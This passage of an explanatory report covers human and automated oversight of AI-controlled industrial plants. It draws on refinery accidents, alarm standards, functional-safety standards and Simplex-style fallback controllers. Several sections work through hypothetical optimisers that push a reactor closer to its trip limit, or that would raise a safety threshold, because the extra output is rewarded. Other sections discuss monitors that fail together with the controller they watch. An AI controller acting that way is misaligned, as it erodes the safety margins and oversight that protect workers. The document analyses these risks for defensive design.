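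Liquid kept flowing in and couldn't get out, so several columns and vessels overfilled. The liquid reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a pipe there broke. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Nobody died, but the blast injured people and caused heavy damage.

Before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, operators were trying to solve a problem that their instruments showed incorrectly. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says the screens also lacked an overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more material was entering a column than leaving it. The regulator also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

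Alarms made all of this harder. The usual figure, from the British investigation, is 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, decide whether it matters and respond in that time. The same blocked valve would have caused many of the alarms.

Published guidance allows for far fewer alarms. Under the American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, an operator can very likely handle about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and ten or more in ten minutes count as an alarm flood. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, classes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as excessive. Milford Haven's rate was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes. Even if two operators had shared them equally, each would have had more than twelve times the flood threshold.

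IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. Every alarm seems worthwhile when an engineer adds it, but they become a problem when one fault sets off hundreds of them.

### Texas City: a reading that was wrong

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that included a tower 170 feet (52 m) tall. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

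The tower's level instrument covered only the bottom few feet and was badly calibrated. Once the liquid rose above that range, the instrument showed a level of less than 10 feet that was slowly falling, while the true level climbed to about 158 feet. One high-level alarm had come on during the night and stayed on, and a separate one failed to sound. Liquid spilled over the top of the tower, and much of it escaped through a stack open to the air. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

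The level reading would have reassured an operator who watched it closely. The difference between the flow into the tower and the flow out showed that something was wrong, but the two flows appeared on separate screens, and the operator was also responsible for two other units. People already knew the instruments were unreliable. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005), investigators said that staff should not have started the tower because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning.

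An alarm-rate target wouldn't have prevented this accident. The control room could have met the target while the tower filled, because the one alarm that should have sounded did not. A low alarm rate means that operators have time to read their alarms, but not that the alarms cover every dangerous fault.

### How long does a problem wait?

Companies often automate in order to let one person supervise more equipment. A simple calculation shows why this can go wrong quite suddenly.

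Suppose each line in an invented factory needs an operator's attention twice an hour, at random moments, and each problem takes six minutes on average to handle. Two lines would keep one operator busy 40% of the time, and four lines 80%. If handling times also vary randomly, the standard formula for such a queue is

average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For two lines this is 6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 4 minutes. For four lines it is 6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 24 minutes.

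| Lines per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait | Problems that wait over 10 minutes | Problems that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.5 minutes | 5% | Almost none |
| 2 | 40% | 4 minutes | 15% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 9 minutes | 31% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 24 minutes | 57% | 11% |

Doubling the number of lines from two to four makes the average wait six times as long. An operator of four lines is free for 12 minutes in every hour, but a fifth line would use up all of that time and the backlog would keep growing. A manager who sees the 12 free minutes might reasonably think the operator could handle a fifth line.

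If two operators share four lines and either can deal with any problem, the average wait is just over a minute, compared with 4 minutes if each has two lines of their own. But both operators then have to know all four lines well, and Bainbridge's point about keeping an up-to-date picture of the process suggests this is difficult.

The formula assumes that every line keeps running and producing new problems while it waits. If each line instead paused until the operator came, it couldn't produce a second problem in the meantime, and the average wait with four lines would fall to about 4 minutes. Pausing would reduce the factory's output, though, and some processes can't pause safely.

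Whether 24 minutes is too long depends on the process. On the invented bracket line, which makes 40 brackets a minute, a wrong oven temperature would affect 960 brackets in that time, compared with 160 in 4 minutes. Either delay would be acceptable if the brackets could go through the oven again. But a robot arm moving towards a person can injure them within a second, so even an operator with no other task would react too late. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that faults that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a plant that can't have one should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

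The Texas City tower filled for more than three hours, so a 24-minute wait would have left plenty of time to act if the operator had known there was a problem. The calculation counts time only from when a problem reaches the operator, but in both refineries the crew lost most of their time before that. A better estimate would add up the time the fault stays hidden, the time it waits in the queue and the time the operator needs to understand it. On the invented line that glues housings, weak joints stayed hidden for an average of 61 hours, so hiring more operators would barely have helped.

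### What a learned controller adds

Operators usually notice a fault because the plant does something unusual. Unusual behavior is a less reliable sign of a fault under a learned controller, because companies install one partly to find settings that nobody has tried. That is why operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant phoned about valve moves that, by the company's account, were sound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller makes 50 surprising moves a month and one of them is a fault. An operator recognises 80% of faults but also suspects 20% of the good moves. The operator will question about 11 moves a month and, on average, be right about less than one of them. After half a year of phoning a colleague about moves that turn out to be fine, even a diligent operator will sensibly phone less often, and so miss more faults.

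Operators can also mistake a fault for an improvement. When the AI on the gluing line lowers the oven to 172 °C, energy costs fall and every housing passes inspection. An operator who has seen the AI find several real savings has good reason to think this is another one.

A learned controller may make a failing part harder to notice than a simple controller would. A simple controller compensates for a clogged heater by gradually opening one valve, which an operator can see. A learned controller that can adjust steam, feed and cooling together may spread the correction across all three, so that none of them looks unusual.

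The controller's supplier could help by displaying a prediction beside each unusual move, for example that the level will be back on target in ten minutes. Operators can check that prediction even though they can't easily judge the move itself. For a learned policy, engineers might need a separate model of the plant to make the prediction. These checks would catch moves that fail quickly, but not slower damage, such as a joint that breaks the next year.

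### People who supervise AI agents

Recent research on supervising AI is mostly about office work and programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The paper describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

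The code was hard to review because the developers had not written it. Some treated passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews show what experienced people say they do, but not how many mistakes they missed.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. However, people who look only for typical mistakes will find unusual ones only by chance.

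*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a broader argument, close to Bainbridge's, that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. According to the paper, people who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve, while relying on the AI makes them worse at the underlying task. This is a position paper, and the studies it draws on include coding and essay writing. Its account of what could happen in a control room is plausible, but it does not measure the effect there.

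Some of these findings may not transfer to plants, because a developer can usually postpone a review, while a process operator supervises a process that keeps running. Plants also have advantages, such as physical measurements that don't depend on the AI and established procedures for shift handovers. The habit most likely to transfer is treating a passed test as proof that nothing is wrong. A supervisor whose camera approves every housing is in much the same position as a developer whose code passes every test, because both tests cover only what somebody thought to check.

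### Better screens and fewer alarms

Engineers know how to address many of these problems. Both refineries needed screens that compared how much entered a vessel with how much left it, and such screens cost little compared with an explosion. Displays can also show what an automatic system is doing and why. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which such displays helped people accept more of the system's good proposals and reject more of its bad ones. In some experiments, people also responded faster.

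Transparent displays may help less with the systems that most need them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that these displays helped people supervise the automation of individual components. The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure itself. An AI that runs a whole section of a plant is probably more like the automation in that experiment than in the others.

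Ranking alarms by their consequences also helps, because operators can then deal with the dangerous ones first. A common recommendation is to give only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. At Milford Haven, 5% of the 275 alarms would have been about 14 urgent ones in 11 minutes, which is still a flood by the American standard. The plant would also have needed software that grouped alarms with a common cause or suppressed those that followed from another.

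Ranking alarms also doesn't help with a fault that produces no alarm. At Milford Haven, the signal from the valve indicated that it was open when it was shut. A plant can catch such errors by comparing instruments that should agree, for example by raising an alarm when a valve is shown as open but nothing flows through it.

### Drills and planned manual operation

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If the plant can't allow that, it has to provide practice on a simulator.

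Regular manual operation gives up some of an AI's savings, but the loss needn't be large. If an AI saves steam in proportion to the hours it runs, an hour of manual control in every eight-hour shift would give up an eighth of the saving. Operators would also find out whether they could still run the process, and they would do so while it was healthy and a colleague was available to help. If an hour of manual control is too risky on a quiet afternoon, the plant shouldn't rely on it in an emergency. For dangerous or very unstable processes, operators may have to practise only on a simulator.

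Simulators let operators rehearse events that are too rare or too dangerous to try on the plant. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. A drill might give operators a wrong level reading and time how long they take to check the flows.

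Operators need more training as automation improves, because a nearly perfect system gives them little of the practice they would get from handling several upsets a week. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. That cost could offset some of the savings for a company that bought the automation to reduce staff.

Plants also need to check whether the practice works. *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, a study of electricity network operators, recommends regular formal training and jobs that include some non-routine work. It also suggests regularly testing operators' ability to assess a situation, to catch any decline before an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues recommend staff rotation, training in how to recognise fatigue, and deliberate pauses at important decisions. These pauses should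 be rare, or operators will click through them as well.

Creating artificial faults to keep operators alert is risky. Bainbridge warned that making the computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Drills on a simulator or a copy of the screens avoid this problem if everyone knows they may happen.

### AI that monitors AI

Human attention lapses after half an hour of monitoring, so software is a sensible choice for watching another AI. It could compare the AI's actions with past operation, check for drifting sensors and call an operator only when something seems wrong. Bainbridge argued that if a computer can work out the right values, it should also do the monitoring.

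Operators will come to rely on the monitor, though, and may then be worse at noticing a fault if the monitor fails too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in which people doing a simulated air traffic task had two aids, one that resolved conflicts and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. When the first aid failed and the highlighting still worked, the highlighting helped people notice the failure. When the highlighting failed too, people did worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had been looking only where the highlighting directed them.

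A monitor is most useful when it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the controller. Suppose the controller makes ten serious mistakes a year and the monitor catches 90% of such mistakes. If their failures are unrelated, about one mistake a year gets through. But if half of the controller's mistakes come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, the monitor may miss all five of those, letting five or six mistakes through each year in total. An operator who has learned to wait for the monitor's warning is unlikely to catch them.

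Buying the second AI from another supplier wouldn't solve this if both read the same level instrument. A useful monitor for the Texas City tower would have needed different measurements more than intelligence. A few lines of code could have compared the flow into and out of the tower and warned the operator that liquid had been entering for three hours and none had left.

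## What do independent safety systems protect, and what do they leave open?

Some faults develop faster than any operator can react, and others stay hidden until it is too late to intervene. Where such a fault could hurt people, plants rely on a safety system that is separate from the control system, and designing it is called functional safety. The safety system responds to physical conditions such as temperature or pressure, so it works the same way whether an operator, a fixed program or an AI caused the problem. But its protection also depends on how often it has to act, which an AI optimiser can change.

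### From a hazard to a reliability target

The main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and many industries have their own versions of it. Whether a company has to follow it depends on the law and its contracts. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats the standard's definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A safety function is intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event".

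Suppose a reactor makes resin at a little over 130 °C. Above about 165 °C, the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the vessel may burst. To prevent this, the engineers specify that when a separate thermometer reaches 150 °C, a simple logic unit shuts the feed valve and starts emergency cooling. Operators call this a trip.

The engineers then decide how reliable the function has to be. Each time it has to act is called a demand. If the reactor reaches 150 °C once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst vessel at most once in 1,000 years, the function may fail on no more than one demand in 100. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, a page by the automation equipment maker Omron, describes the same way of working out the required reliability from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate.

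IEC 61508 groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Intertek (2026), a certification company, lists the bands as follows.

| Level | Share of demands on which the function fails | Dangerous failures per hour, used when demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
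| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures are less exact than they look, because a SIL is partly a calculation and partly a judgement about how well people did their jobs. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks or a relay burns out, since parts wear out at fairly steady rates, but mistakes in the design, the program or the maintenance instructions have no such rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that these systematic failures generally can't be given a probability. It instead requires careful working methods, and lets a company that has met all the requirements claim the target figure.

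Safety functions are also only the second choice for reducing risk. TR 5469 gives the accepted order of priority as designing the danger out, then adding guards and protective devices, then warning users. Under that order, a resin recipe that couldn't overheat would be better than any trip.

### What an optimiser does to the accident rate

Suppose the engineers install a function that fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. To a first approximation,

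accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failing on demand

With one demand in ten years, this is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or one accident in 2,000 years.

The company then gives an AI control of the reactor's temperature. The reactor makes more resin when it runs hotter, so the AI runs it closer to the limit, and the safety function now trips once a year. The safety system is unchanged and just as reliable as before, but the accident rate rises to 1 × 0.005 per year, or one in 200 years. Over a 30-year working life, the chance of a burst vessel rises from 1.5% to 14%.

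A small rise in reactor temperature can make safety trips much more frequent. If the reactor's highest daily temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 °C, raising its average by 3.4 °C increases trips from one in ten years to one a year.

The AI's objective may well favour this. Suppose the hotter reactor earns an extra €200 a day, and each trip costs €20,000 in lost production. Running hotter then brings in €73,000 a year in extra resin and loses about €18,000 to the extra trips. If a burst vessel would cost €50 million, the expected cost of accidents rises by €225,000 a year, excluding injuries. But the plant would have to run for centuries before that cost showed up reliably in the AI's data.

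The plant's managers could easily miss it too. Each trip means the safety system worked, and there is a 37% chance that the first year passes without one. Two trips in a year would be strong evidence, since that would happen in only about one year in 200 at the old rate, but even at the new rate it would happen in only about one year in four. The daily peaks are much more informative, and a month of them would show a rise of 3.4 °C quite clearly if someone plotted them.

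To get back to one accident in 2,000 years, the company would need a safety function that fails on no more than 0.05% of demands, which means SIL 3 and probably more equipment. It could also forbid the AI to raise the temperature. In one example, TR 5469 describes AI that raises or lowers the demand rate as having an indirect impact on safety. An AI that held the temperature steadier without raising it would make the reactor safer. If trips fell to one in 40 years, the accident rate would be one in 8,000 years.

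Multiplying the two numbers works only while demands are rare. Suppose the function fails because of hidden hardware faults, which arise once in 100 years on average. Suppose also that a yearly test always finds them. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, which gives the 0.5%. The table compares the simple multiplication with a calculation that allows for the tests.

| Demands | Years per accident, by multiplication | Years per accident, allowing for yearly tests |
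|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 2,000 | 2,070 |
| One a year | 200 | 270 |
| 10 a year | 20 | 110 |
| 100 a year | 2 | 100 |

The right-hand column levels off at 100 years because accidents can't be more frequent than the faults that cause them. With 100 demands a year, a demand will almost always expose the fault before the test does. The standard therefore uses dangerous failures per hour when there is more than one demand a year. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* gives this boundary. One fault in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1. So if the AI causes two trips a year instead of one, the same thermometer and valves drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

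### How far away must a robot start to stop?

For a robot without a fence, the dangerous event is a person coming within reach while it moves. The safety function stops the robot when a sensor registers someone too close, so engineers have to calculate how close is too close. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers this calculation, which used to be in a separate technical specification. In simplified form:

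distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and, if it slows down evenly, another 0.15 m while braking, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.89 m. An engineer who doesn't know how the robot slows down would assume it moves at full speed until it stops, which gives 1.04 m.

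The allowances can matter as much as the rest. They cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand may extend beyond what the sensor detects. If the sensor detects only a person's trunk, an outstretched arm could add 0.8 m.

An AI that chooses the robot's speed also changes the distance. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop. The person now covers 1.12 m and the robot 0.8 m, so the total more than doubles, to 1.92 m. The safety function must either always assume the robot's top speed or measure its speed with separate equipment. It shouldn't rely on the speed in the AI's plan, because the plan may be wrong.

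The calculation also makes assumptions about how fast people move and where they start. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the first example's 0.4 seconds and could reach the robot while it was still moving. A sensor that covers only the entrance doesn't protect a person who is already inside, like the forklift driver at Ottogi SF. To protect people inside, a sensor has to cover the whole area and keep the robot stopped while anyone is there.

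A factory might want to replace a simple laser scanner with an AI camera, which could distinguish people from passing carts and so stop the robot less often. If the camera took 0.4 seconds to recognise a person instead of 0.1, the required separation distance at 1 m/s would grow from 0.89 m to 1.67 m. The factory could easily calculate this increase, but it would find it much harder to estimate how often the camera would miss someone.

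### Inside the safety function, or underneath it

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. An AI can perform the safety function itself, as the camera would. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that an AI controls, as the reactor's trip does. Engineers can also use AI when designing a safety function, for example to help write its program.

The report sorts AI technology into classes by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs extra methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the report's text unchanged, places deep learning models most likely in class II or III. The report combines these classes with "usage levels", which describe where the AI works. The examples below are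 illustrations, except for the one about demand rates.

| Usage level | Example | What is possible with class III AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: inside the safety system | A camera that stops a robot | No known sufficient method |
| B: only in developing the safety system | A tool that helps write the trip's program | No known sufficient method |
| C: outside it, but able to affect it | An optimiser that changes the demand rate | No known sufficient method |
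| D: outside it and unable to affect it | An optimiser with enforced limits and no link to the trip | Existing standards apply |

Level D is the only level at which the class of AI doesn't matter, and the only one at which the AI may keep learning while it runs. TR 5469 is a guide and doesn't require a conventional safety function around the AI, but it makes that arrangement by far the easiest to justify. It also says that a structure that can tolerate a failure is preferable to only improving the quality of the AI.

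This is largely because people can check a simple function thoroughly. The reactor's trip has one input and one threshold, and a technician can test it over its whole range in an afternoon. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera, so the engineers would have to rely on statistics. To show with 95% confidence that a camera misses no more than 0.1% of people, they would need 2,995 test cases in a row without a miss. That number is manageable, but the result holds only if the test pictures resemble the scenes in the factory, including people in the awkward positions that maintenance requires. The Indian edition of the report also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

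There is still a good argument for using AI inside safety functions. Cameras could detect dangers that no conventional sensor can, such as a person asleep behind a fixture, and an imperfect camera may be better than nothing. A sensible compromise is to keep the conventional scanner and let the camera trigger additional stops. If the camera misses something, people are no less protected than before, provided they haven't started to rely on it.

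An optimiser may not belong in level D even if its computer has no connection to the safety system. The AI on the resin reactor had no such connection, and it still multiplied the accident rate by ten. TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" at this level. A company would therefore also have to limit what the AI does to the process, so that trips stay about as rare as the original calculation assumed.

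Binding rules for this are still being written. TR 5469's successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the requirements will cover the same three uses of AI. The comment period for the draft examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as a draft and found no existing standard on the subject.

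The third edition of IEC 61508 may come out sooner. Voting on its general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains in force until the new one is published. The 2025 draft accepted class II AI only in combination with TS 22440 and did not cover class III. If the final text keeps that wording, companies could have a new standard that refers them to a specification they can't yet buy.

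### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

A trip usually stops production, so operators prefer to avoid one. TR 5469 describes a way to step in earlier. The learned controller runs the process while a simple controller built without AI stands by, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the process gets too close to a limit. Computer scientists have worked on this idea since the 1990s under the name Simplex. With this design, engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback controller thoroughly, but they can assume the learned controller might do anything.

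The difficult part is choosing the moment to switch. On the resin reactor, the engineers want the fallback to keep the temperature below 148 °C, just under the trip. The monitor checks every 30 seconds. In that time the AI can heat the reactor by at most 1 °C. When the fallback turns on full cooling, the temperature still rises another 3 °C before it starts to fall, because the vessel and the reaction don't respond at once. The rule is therefore

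temperature now + 1 °C + 3 °C ≤ 148 °C

The AI can operate without restriction up to 144 °C, and above that the fallback takes over. If the monitor waited until 148 °C, the reactor could still reach 152 °C and trip.

Real processes have more than one variable, so the boundary becomes a region of temperatures, pressures and flows from which the fallback can always keep the process safe. Engineers call this region an invariant set and can calculate it using barrier functions. The Indian edition of TR 5469 notes that these sets are usually conservative, so the fallback sometimes takes over when the AI would have kept the process safe. A simple cap on the AI's commands has a different drawback. If the cap is tight enough to be safe in every situation, it largely determines what the AI does, and installing the AI brings little benefit.

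On the invented reactor, the takeovers would also give an early warning. With the daily peaks described above, the temperature passed 144 °C on about 4 days a year before the AI raised it, and would pass it on about 21 days a year afterwards. Staff would notice that increase within a few months, but might need years to detect it from the trips.

The 3 °C was measured at one plant at one time. If scale builds up in the cooling jacket and the temperature rises by 5 °C after the fallback takes over, a takeover at 144 °C can end at 150 °C, and the reactor trips. The engineers would have to repeat the measurement regularly. They also need a fallback that works. At the Yokkaichi column, the alternative to the AI was people setting two valves by hand, and some processes can't simply be cooled down and paused.

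The monitor could instead look for signs that the AI is operating in conditions it wasn't trained for, such as sensor readings unlike those in its training data. This would catch some problems earlier, but TR 5469 raises doubts about this approach. When there are many sensors, a simple range check on each one will rarely find the gaps in the training data, because each reading can be normal while the combination is new.

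### Harm that no limit covers

A safety function prevents a specific event that someone anticipated, and it needs something to measure. On the line that glues housings, a safety function would not have reacted to the weak joints, because a cool oven doesn't endanger the people near it.

IEC 61508 is mainly about protecting people and the environment, but the 2025 draft allows companies to use it to protect equipment or products too. The glue factory could define weak joints as the dangerous event and install a function that blocks any setting below 178 °C. But engineers can use the standard's method only to work out how reliably to enforce a limit, and they would still have to find the right limit themselves.

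Waste is similar. An optimiser that uses 5% more raw material than necessary costs money every hour without putting anyone in danger.

Slow damage is more worrying because it can end in an accident. Suppose the resin reactor's welds can withstand 20,000 cycles of heating and cooling. Operators put it through one cycle a day, so the welds would last about 55 years. Now suppose an AI saves energy by using ten smaller swings a day, each as damaging as one of the old cycles. The welds would then last five and a half years. The temperature would never approach 150 °C, so the trip would not act, even on the day a weld cracked. Such frequent cycling is realistic, since the learned controller at Darmstadt constantly switched its storage tank between charging and discharging, though nobody reported any damage.

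Engineers list a plant's hazards by considering how people will use it, including foreseeable misuse. They know from experience roughly what operators do. A learned controller may run the plant at combinations of settings that no operator has tried, so the company should repeat the hazard analysis before it hands over control and whenever it retrains the controller.

### Buncefield: two protections, neither of them working

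The reactor calculation assumed that tests find every hidden fault. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, testing could itself disable a safety device. The fullest account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to a tank that could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level. At 3.05 the next morning it stuck, and the screen went on showing the same level while the tank filled. The gauge's three alarms, set at increasing heights, all depended on its reading, so none could sound. A separate switch near the top should have shut the incoming valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did neither. By 5.37 petrol was running out of the vents in the roof.

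The petrol formed a cloud about 360 m across, which exploded just after 6 o'clock. The spark probably came from the pump for the fire-fighting water, which had started when somebody pressed the fire alarm. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

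The switch failed because of a missing padlock. To test it, staff raised a lever that imitated a full tank. Afterwards, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The company that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the lever could stay in or drop to a position where the switch didn't work. An estimate of how fast the switch's parts wear out would not have included this failure. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warned that such a switch could pass its test and still be useless in normal operation.

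The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they didn't always record the fault. The tank was supposed to have two separate protections, but while the switch was out of action, it depended on the gauge and on somebody noticing when it stuck.

The switch and the gauge measured the level in different ways, which is the kind of independence engineers usually check. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same management team had failed to supervise either. The regulators add that a weakness in either device made the depot more dependent on the other. A safety system and an AI controller could share a weakness in the same way, for instance if one technician calibrates the thermometers of both with the same faulty instrument.

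The Buncefield depot's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and its supervisors were under pressure to fit more fuel into the same tanks. The supervisors routinely used the alarms to tell them when a tank was full, sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally went beyond the "high-high" one. Alarms meant to warn of a mistake had become part of normal operation. An AI rewarded for throughput would have the same reason to use the space above the alarm levels, and it could do so on every delivery.

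An AI that relied on the gauge would also have kept filling the tank that night. A comparison between the level and the delivery could have helped, much like the missing flow comparison at Texas City. The regulators say later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function that was already installed at Buncefield, but staff had not been using it properly and it was apparently set up wrongly for this tank.

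### Keeping the AI out of the safety system

Attackers can also break independence. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The draft of IEC 61508 requires companies to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves security measures to other standards.

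An AI wouldn't need to be malicious to do something similar if it had permission to change the safety system. Raising a trip's threshold from 150 to 155 °C would reduce trips and increase output, so an optimiser able to make that change would be rewarded for it. Such permissions can exist without anyone deciding to grant them. At Buncefield, the gauge system let everyone in the control room change any parameter, including the alarm settings. The regulators found no sign that this contributed to the explosion, but software logged in with an operator's account could have made the same changes.

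An AI controller may need to read the safety system's measurements, since a second thermometer helps it detect when its own has drifted, but it doesn't need to write to that system. A plant can enforce this with a data link that physically carries signals in only one direction, and can allow threshold changes only at the safety controller itself, by a person with a key.

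## Can an AI-run line be stopped safely?

Some production lines are safer to stop than others, though people who put an AI in charge of one usually assume that they can switch it off. On some lines, the robots halt about a second after someone presses a button. On others, such as a glass line, a sudden stop could do more damage than most of the AI's mistakes. Switching off only the AI is less disruptive, but something else then has to control the process straight away.

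### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, according to *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a manual from the motor maker JVL.

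Suppose a robot arm is swinging a heavy casting from one machine to another. According to *A Glossaries*, an appendix to a robot manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path and might hit something. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, and the power goes off after one second or once the arm stands still. Category 2 suits a short pause, such as letting a cart pass, because the arm can carry on immediately.

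According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Either way the motors end up without power, so faulty software can't move them again. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* lists the emergency stop on the company's arms as category 1.

The standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing. That includes any command from an AI. Engineers must also design the stop so that nobody has to think through its consequences before pressing the button. This is demanding because the stop must not create new dangers. If a magnet holds a spinning workpiece, for example, the magnet may have to stay on so that the part doesn't fly off.

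Some robots can't meet these requirements by braking. A humanoid robot balances by constantly moving its joints, and if they suddenly lock, it falls over and may hurt someone, according to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project looking for an alternative. ISO's *Robotics*, a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, is still a committee draft.

### Processes that have to keep running

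A robot cell can usually halt within a second and stay halted for a week. Many processes can't safely stop that quickly or for that long. A glass furnace runs continuously for years because cooling would set the glass and could crack the brick lining. Other furnaces stay hot for hours after the burners go out, so their cooling water has to keep flowing.

If someone cuts the steam to a distillation column, vapour stops rising and the liquid inside runs down, mixing substances that the column had separated. Restoring a pure product can take hours. In a chip plant, a power cut can ruin the wafers inside the machines, and other wafers may spoil from waiting too long for their next step. The fans that remove toxic gases must always keep running.

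In the hypothetical resin reactor, the reaction produces its own heat, so cooling has to continue for as long as the reaction does. A button that cut all power would also stop the cooling pumps, and the vessel might burst.

ISO notes that a stop may need a predetermined shutdown sequence, and its emergency-stop standard doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a similar exception.

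In these plants, operators therefore need a way to switch off the AI without stopping the process. At the Yokkaichi column, they can switch back to the ordinary control system. The fallback may be a simple controller, a fixed program or a person, but it has to be ready at any moment, even when the process is already going wrong.

### Handing over without a jolt

A fallback controller can cause an upset simply by taking over. Suppose the AI is holding a steam valve 62% open and the temperature is steady at 2 degrees below its setpoint. The fallback is a PID controller. With invented constants, and leaving out the term for the rate of change, its formula is

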